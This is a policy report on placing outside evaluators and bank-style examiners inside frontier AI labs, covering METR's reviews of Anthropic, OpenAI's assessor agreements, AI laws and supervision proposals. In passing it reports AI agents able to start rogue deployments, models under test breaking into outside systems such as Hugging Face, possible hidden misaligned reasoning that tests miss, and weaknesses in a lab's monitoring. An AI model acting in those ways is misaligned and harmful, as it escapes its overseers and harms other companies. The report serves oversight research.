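METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its biggest disagreement was that Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to spell it out, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. These changes mostly improved Anthropic's argument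 without making the model safer, but METR also recommended practical steps, including better tracking of incidents and more tests.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR, which had seen the redacted passages, considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. The cuts were small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how successive models differ, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR judged the cuts reasonable on balance but recommended a summary of some redacted evidence about the differences between models, which Anthropic added.

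In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and published separate versions of its review for the February and March editions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that the risk from AI automating research was low. METR then updated its review to reflect Anthropic's planned changes. It published both versions and explained the differences, so outsiders could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

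### One report on four companies

In February 2026, while still reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR began a project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private information METR could disclose, and METR used that information in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

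METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed what harmful actions the agents were capable of, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

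The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions. METR acknowledges that the arrangement had other weaknesses. A company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its private information, so one that became uncomfortable could have been left out of the report. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

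METR also explains how its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it could not firmly defend them and they had little bearing on the main question. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Bank supervisors conduct horizontal reviews for the opposite reason, to see which firms are lagging. METR's public report therefore gave readers a picture of the industry but little help in judging any single lab. The Federal Reserve's published totals of supervisory findings have the same limitation. But the Federal Reserve's examiners can act on what they know about each bank, while METR could only report privately to each company and hope it acted.

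### METR inside Anthropic

The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 go further than those of the four-company pilot. The six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

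Anthropic said its evaluators should know how to assess frontier models and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It had also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on narrower terms than METR's. The company said the announcement followed from both its September commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

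METR's people therefore have broad access, but Anthropic can remove material from what they publish. How much that matters depends on what Anthropic removes, and METR's November assessment, described below, was an early indication.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes extensively from the terms.

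OpenAI gives each of the four assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and conversations with engineers, but the assessors do not have an employee's general access. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models and using them internally.

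Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three, and both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

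METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another METR study of its monitoring.

Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers correct problems during training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment, which seems fair given that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Judged by the three tests in this report's opening section, Goodfire's work could still help find and fix problems without giving outsiders much more reason for trust.

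The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | – | – | – |
| Scope | Risk assessment, with near-employee access | Whether models could subvert OpenAI's intentions undetected | One large training run; a monitoring study agreed in principle | Model internals during training | Part of the first phase on alignment and safeguards |
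| Who chooses the questions | – | The agreement names four claims | METR, within the selected run | The agreement sets the main objective | Transluce works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may request removal of confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential material | OpenAI may redact confidential material | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
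| Delay | – | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Right to state what was withheld | METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | – | – | – |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can look for logs that confirm it. If there are none, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may not report what the engineer said, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

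The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, and an auditor should not publish office rumours as findings. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from casual conversation, which Charnock and colleagues expected to be one of the main benefits of placing evaluators inside a lab. Apollo's right to report a refusal offsets this only partly, because readers who learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something cannot tell whether the matter was trivial or alarming.

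In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and Mowshowitz argues that access limited to particular projects does not meet that promise. OpenAI said the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomes the agreements, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily, and he hopes the pilot will lead to the broader access Altman promised.

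Judging by the published terms, the criticism of the auditors' access is correct. An employee can follow a problem from one project to another, whereas METR's first OpenAI assessment covers one selected training run. The narrow scope does help readers, who will know what METR was trying to find out and can notice if it fails to answer. Apollo has agreed to list the questions it could not assess, and readers may learn as much about the arrangement from that list as from Apollo's findings.

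### The November 2026 assessment

METR's study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic is the clearest example so far of what an auditor with deep access can tell the public. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR published the results on 5 November in two documents, an assessment of the acceleration and a review of what Anthropic had told the public about it in August.

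METR estimated that speed had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear requirements, and METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. According to Brinsa, this was the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

At twice the old speed, Anthropic would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in six months. Given METR's uncertainty, it might take between four and nine months, which is a wide range for anyone planning safety work. But even nine months would be faster than before, and until November the public had depended mainly on Anthropic for information about this speedup.

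Anthropic had a very broad right to redact any private information from METR's post. It redacted most of METR's best evidence but none of its main conclusions about risk. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the material, that it could speed up other developers, is plausible. The study was about what makes a lab faster, so detailed evidence might have shown competitors how to speed up their own work. Publishing it could have worsened the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

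The redactions still left readers at a serious disadvantage. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Independent scientists could have helped interpret it, but they could not see the data. The redactions in the 2025 review were small, and METR had told readers that few of them affected its conclusions, whereas the evidence missing in November was central. By Cotra's standard, the public received a careful verdict and an honest description of the gaps, but not enough information to reach its own view.

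METR's other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, which can be reached through either an observed or an expected speed-up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

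METR also thought the August report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement that the speed-up was below two was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to two.

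Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. The review is some evidence against that, because METR published an unwelcome judgment in the month Anthropic was planning to list its shares. It does not address Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

METR's criticism reached the public late. The risk report described the situation as of 15 July. When it came out in August, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even a month had become a long time in AI. METR's review came 16 weeks after 15 July. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would have made more progress in those 16 weeks than it previously made in seven months.

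On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The timing does not show that METR's review prompted the statement. Anthropic said it based the statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The statement therefore neither confirms nor contradicts METR's view that the models of July might already have crossed the threshold.

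## What laws and proposals would put examiners inside AI labs?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom yet stations government examiners inside an AI lab. The EU can demand documents and access to models, while California and New York rely mainly on what labs report. The American and British government bodies that test models need the labs' cooperation. Academics and an advocacy group have proposed something closer to bank supervision, and labs have proposed weaker forms of it.

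### Why supervise instead of writing rules?

Peter Wills makes the fullest case for government examiners in a legal article. His summary, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by GovAI, describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with discretion. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening a formal investigation. They can then decide how to respond, starting with informal advice and becoming stricter if that fails.

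Wills favours supervision because the alternatives seem inadequate. Laws that specify which tests a lab must run and which safeguards it must install would soon be out of date because AI changes so fast. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, so a strict rule written today might hold back useful work without preventing the harm that eventually matters.

Broad principles would last longer than specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests, for example, requiring developers to keep risks at "an acceptable level". But such a principle means little until someone examines what a particular lab is doing and decides whether it is acceptable. The paper therefore combines principles with investigative powers, considerable discretion for regulators and checks by independent third parties, which is close to Wills's position.

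Liability is another alternative, since labs that had to pay for the damage their models caused would have a reason to be careful. Wills doubts that this works for risks to society as a whole, such as a model helping someone develop weapons. Courts usually act after the harm, and a company cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability also has some perverse effects, which other institutions must counter. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate labs before anything goes wrong. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, has more faith in liability and would make developers insure against it, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments of the danger.

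Governments could also approve each model before release, as they do with new drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that this suits AI because developers build models in similar stages, so a regulator would have natural points at which to check them. Companies would also have a reason to share safety information, since they would need it to win approval. But problems can arise between checkpoints. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still in internal testing. A regulator could add an earlier checkpoint, perhaps before a large training run, but it would still see the lab only at checkpoints. Wills's supervisors, by contrast, could learn about new capabilities before the public did and watch how a lab used its own AI tools.

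In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

Success is the hardest of these conditions to establish in advance. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, make arbitrary decisions, take on too many tasks or attract hackers who want the labs' secrets, but he considers these problems manageable. American banking is a weaker precedent than when he wrote, because the OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed the discretion he wants to copy. They did not need Congress to change the law, so new leadership could also make a supervisor of AI labs much weaker.

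Wills's scheme would forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and ask for more when something worried them. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one lab to another. They would delay or restrict models only if they found serious risks.

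Before the current interest in bank-style supervision, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed a supervisory authority that could request information, investigate on site and require audits. It also suggested that the authority publicly name developers that broke the rules, which would make its supervision less confidential than that of banks.

### Continuous supervision by a dedicated team

An annual examiner's visit would count as supervision, but it might miss much of what a lab does with new models before release. A predictable schedule also lets a firm prepare for the examination instead of fixing underlying problems. Continuous supervision would combine frequent reports, regular meetings and data from the lab's own monitoring systems with occasional deeper investigations.

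Examination works best with a team assigned to a single company, because the team gets to know the company's systems and learns whom to ask. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. This is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms to watch. Large banks and nuclear power stations meet both conditions, as does frontier AI as long as only a handful of companies are at the frontier. If many more companies caught up, the government would have to assign fewer examiners to each lab or choose which labs to examine most closely.

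An examination team's legal access and knowledge of the firm matter more than a permanent desk at the lab. British bank supervisors generally don't have permanent desks at the banks they supervise. For AI, the best reason to work on site is security, because examiners who study a model's internals at the lab don't need to take away a copy of its weights.

Even a large team of examiners would depend on the lab to select and summarise much of its information. METR and Redwood Research had this problem at OpenAI in July, when they had more material than they could read. A supervisor with legal powers could demand the original records behind a suspicious summary, but it would first have to notice that the summary was suspicious. AI also lacks the accepted measures of risk that banking and nuclear power have. That strengthens the case for using judgment instead of fixed rules, but makes examiners'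 judgments harder for others to check.

### The Wharton proposal

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued for the bank model in the *Wall Street Journal* on 18 May, nearly four months before Amodei's essay. Conti-Brown is also one of the historians of bank supervision on whom Tarullo draws. *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post, quotes the article's main points. Conti-Brown and Werbach call bank supervision "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They write that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for a single approval.

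The proposal would fund an AI supervisor with fees from the industry. The president would appoint its leaders with the Senate's consent and could remove them, but its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure. Confidentiality is part of the appeal for the proposal's proponents, because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely make public.

The blog post replies that examiners failed to prevent the bank failures of 2023, and that the government is too prone to leaks and Chinese espionage to hold AI labs' secrets. The worry about espionage is reasonable because intruders have already reached sensitive information at the OCC. The bank failures show that examiners can miss or tolerate serious problems, but not that banks would be safer without examiners. The post also cites the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling, under which courts no longer defer to agencies'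 interpretations of unclear laws. Congress could still give an AI supervisor broad discretion, but it would be wise to do so explicitly.

Protecting an agency's staff may not prevent political control if its leaders can still be removed. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that any federal agency will be subject to such control now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

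### What existing laws allow

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers now in force. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse these requests. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

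These articles do not mention entering a lab. Article 75 separately gives the AI Office the powers of a product regulator over a system such as a chatbot when the same company built the underlying model, and under EU product law those powers can include on-site inspection. But the act mainly covers models and systems on the European market, and it gives officials less power over an unreleased model in California than a bank examiner has over a bank's internal affairs.

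Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security-related information. The act does not generally require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, so the public may learn as little from them as it does from a bank examination. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

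California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reveals more about what happens before release. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Labs must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

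The incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year. The state therefore receives confidential information about unreleased models, but only what the labs choose to include in their summaries. SB 53 doesn't give any official the right to enter a lab and check a summary against the underlying records. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies this large.

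New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar publication requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that already examines banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports, but the act does not provide for resident examiners at the labs.

The main US federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release under agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets standards but does not regulate. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. The government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, so it also relies on labs to share their models. Both bodies have published some of their evaluations.

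| Body | What it can demand | Can it compel entry to a lab? | Are findings published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, other information and access to models | Not under the rules on models; on-site inspection is possible for some products built on them | No general duty to publish |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No | Annual anonymised report on incidents from 2027 |
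| New York's new oversight office | Incident reports and other required disclosures from 2027 | No | Annual reports |
| US CAISI | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | No | Some |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | No | Some |

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a process for labs to share advanced models with the government before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final order cut this to 30 after industry objections. Newsday reported that the White House described the sharing as voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August to go over the resulting framework, which includes confidentiality provisions.

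Thomas reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Officials could thus stop a model, but they had no routine right to find out what was happening inside the lab that made it. Wills would have them gather information first and use it to decide whether to intervene.

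The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

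A large bank has comparable layers, but government examiners also check whether those layers work. The accord provides for no such examiners. Its outside auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a report to the public or the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text allows that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law, and that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

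A contract with an evaluator would bind a lab more firmly than a moral promise, but it has limits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a lab facing an order to stop work worth years of effort could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, so that a lab that left would lose their business or backing. It is also cautious about copying bank supervision, because a national supervisor has trouble overseeing activity that crosses a border.

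### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Both companies published plans for federal law in June. Anthropic's plan (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate.

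Under Anthropic's standard, readers of these reports should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. Judging by METR's review, Anthropic's own August report fell short of this standard on the speed of AI research.

Under Anthropic's plan, labs would give some information only to the government. They would report critical safety incidents to an agency within 15 days, with an exemption from public records laws, and supply details of their security on request. But the agency would have much less discretion than a bank supervisor. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would bar it from seeking penalties or restrictions based on its own view of the risk. It would first need one of several listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic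 risk by the developer or the evaluator. An examiner who thought that both the lab and its evaluator had missed a danger could therefore do little about it. Anthropic says that a government agency might ideally do the evaluator's job itself one day, which would bring the plan closer to examination.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give government staff a larger role in testing but less power to act on the results. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI also wants annual outside audits of compliance, which Illinois already requires.

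OpenAI's plan comes closest to confidential examination in its proposal for assessing work inside the labs. Private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess security, internal monitoring, highly capable models in internal use, and progress towards AI that improves itself. They would give their findings to CAISI to inform policymakers. Unlike METR's work at Anthropic, these assessments would be required by law.

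OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, so that a weak federal system could not replace a stricter one in California or New York.

By November, Amodei was asking for more than Anthropic had requested in June. The five principles in his outline for legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing the limits on speed, because a regulator could hardly do so without current information from inside the labs.

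### A FINRA for AI

Another group of proposals would leave examination to the industry under government supervision. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Membership is compulsory, members fund the body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overrule it. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it on 14 July. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

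Under Google's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Participation would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Thomas's proposal is much closer to bank examination. The body's enforcement staff would audit how a lab chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. The audits would also cover models that the lab uses only internally. If a lab disputed a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a remedy before any formal ruling. The lab could appeal a ruling to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

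To keep labs from controlling their own regulator, Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board and raise the money from companies that provide computing power, so that no single lab could threaten the budget. He argues that a president would find such a board harder to control than a government agency. Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same money and flexibility, but he notes that it has repeatedly chosen industry bodies when it wanted them.

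Nguyen and colleagues are less confident that a board's composition can solve the problem. They compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when their income came from the companies they rated. They would keep industry money out of setting standards and have public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Labs would have to commit to several years of funding and access together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

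They also propose dividing the results into unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. If the ratings were public, this would reverse a central feature of bank supervision, the confidentiality of ratings. Outsiders could then compare labs without seeing information that might help an attacker, but they would still have to trust whoever assigned the ratings.

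Some writers would go further and let government-licensed private verifiers compete for labs' business. Weil reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball likens this to bank supervision. The comparison is loose, because a bank does not hire its examiner. A verifier that needs customers has a reason to be lenient unless the government watches it closely.

### Government examination in ARI's plan

Of the 2026 plans, ARI's is the closest to bank examination. The government would do most of the checking itself and accredit private verifiers to help. Labs could choose some of their verifiers but would also have to accept audits assigned by the government. If officials had particular cause for concern, they could order a special examination by an accredited verifier.

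Labs would also tell the government in confidence how far AI had automated their research, every quarter and whenever something material changed. The public would get an annual report with combined figures. Quarterly filings alone would not have revealed the acceleration at Anthropic much sooner than METR's review did, but a duty to report material changes might have alerted the government earlier. The public might still never have learned which company was involved.

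| Proposal | Who would check labs | Compulsory? | Who would see the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Private evaluators, with a possible government role later | Yes | The public, with redactions; an agency would receive some information in confidence |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, certified assessors and auditors | Yes | The public for tests before release; CAISI for technical assessments |
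| White House Accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | No | The company's board committee |
| Thomas | Staff of an industry body | Yes | Left open |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | Through agreements that tie funding to access | Unclassified ratings, lab-confidential findings and classified details |
| ARI | Government and accredited verifiers | Yes | The government in confidence; the public would see combined figures |

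Congress has done little despite the number of plans. A bipartisan discussion paper in the House, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI as an agency under the Commerce Department, according to Open Banker. That would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, but its examiners would still need a right of access to enter a lab without the lab's consent.

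## Who would see more, an examiner or an auditor?

An examiner with a bank examiner's legal powers could demand nearly any record an AI lab keeps, whereas an auditor sees only what its agreement with the lab allows. How much either one learns also depends on whether they know what to ask for and whether employees will talk. No government has yet examined an AI lab in this way, so most of the evidence about examiners comes from banking.

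### When the lab says no

Suppose an outsider suspects that a model misbehaved during training and asks for the full training records, which the lab would prefer not to hand over.

If the lab were a national bank, it would find the request hard to refuse, because the examiner's authority under section 481 covers all of a bank's affairs. The statute does not require notice, although examiners usually give it because they need the bank to collect documents. The examiner could question the engineers under oath. The agency could issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, and anyone who corruptly obstructed the examination could go to prison for up to five years. Most banks would comply long before that, if only to protect their rating.

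An auditor can argue for more access, use whatever dispute procedure the agreement provides, or withdraw. It may also be able to tell the public what it was not shown, as Apollo Research did within three weeks of signing its agreement with OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended, and objected to an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, thought Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it had taken on. Transluce said its own pilot also fell short of employee-level access, according to EconoTimes'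 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

The published terms are consistent with both readings. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage, without saying how many. A bank examiner's access does not depend on how the bank interprets such a word. Apollo's main leverage was publicity, and Chen's reply suggests that using it has a downside, since Apollo still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of its four months there.

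Agreed access sometimes works well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But OpenAI had much to gain from a credible outside account of an incident that had harmed another company. A lab has less reason to open its records when nobody outside suspects a problem.

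Labs also have a legal reason to withhold documents from an auditor. Under a 2006 law, a bank that shows an examiner confidential legal advice can still keep that advice from everyone else, including people who are suing the bank. The agencies say they can require banks to hand over such advice, though some bank lawyers dispute this. A lab that shows the same kind of memo to a private auditor may lose the right to withhold it in court. A careful lab would therefore keep some of the most revealing documents about an incident from its auditor, such as legal advice on whether the lab had to report it. Congress could fix this by extending the banks' protection to labs that share documents with approved auditors.

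### What bank examiners know that investors do not

Banks publish detailed accounts every quarter, and investors study them closely, so examiners could spend months finding only what investors already know. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using the composite ratings that the Federal Reserve has given bank holding companies since 2005. All four authors work in the Federal Reserve System.

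They began by predicting each rating from public information. Six financial ratios explained about 68 per cent of the variation in ratings, and a model with 34 variables, including market data, explained 71 per cent. They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the actual rating. For example, a prediction of 2.3 was rounded to 2. If examiners gave that bank a 3, the difference was one grade, which meant they thought the bank was in worse shape than its public figures suggested.

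Such a difference could arise because examiners have private information or merely because they are strict. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore compared cases in which examiners had better or worse access. The differences were about 12 per cent smaller when examiners worked off-site and about 15 per cent smaller when the bank's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve office. They were about 20 per cent smaller for banks with publicly traded shares, which outsiders already knew more about. The effect of distance was larger when the researchers allowed for differences between Federal Reserve offices.

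There is good evidence that examiners learn something by being on site, though the effects are modest and some of the differences in their ratings have nothing to do with information. An examiner whose past ratings had been one grade tougher than expected gave later ratings about a quarter of a grade tougher, even after the researchers controlled for the bank and the year. Examiners were also more lenient before crises and stricter afterwards. An on-site checker would probably have more to discover at an AI lab, because labs publish much less about their internal risks than banks publish about their loans.

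In *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu (2001) tested whether bond investors already knew what examiners had found. They isolated the part of banks' examination ratings that public information could not explain and found that it predicted later changes in bond prices. Prices took several months to reflect what examiners knew. The examiners' advantage was greatest for bad news, which makes sense because managers like to announce good results and keep quiet about poor ones.

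An examiner's advantage fades after the inspection. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors were generally worse than the bond and stock markets at predicting how large bank holding companies would perform, and did relatively well only when they had inspected a company recently. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) found that a model based on public accounts usually predicted a bank's survival better than a rating more than two quarters old. *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) estimated that examiners' private information stayed useful for six to twelve quarters, though for less time at troubled banks. The last two findings are compatible, since an old rating can be less accurate than fresh accounts and still add information to them.

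Findings about an AI lab would become outdated much faster. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen within days or weeks in some cases, and outsiders have no quarterly accounts of a lab's risks to consult in the meantime. A government examiner who visited once a year would therefore know less about a lab's current condition than a private evaluator who worked there all the time.

### Why testing a finished model is not enough

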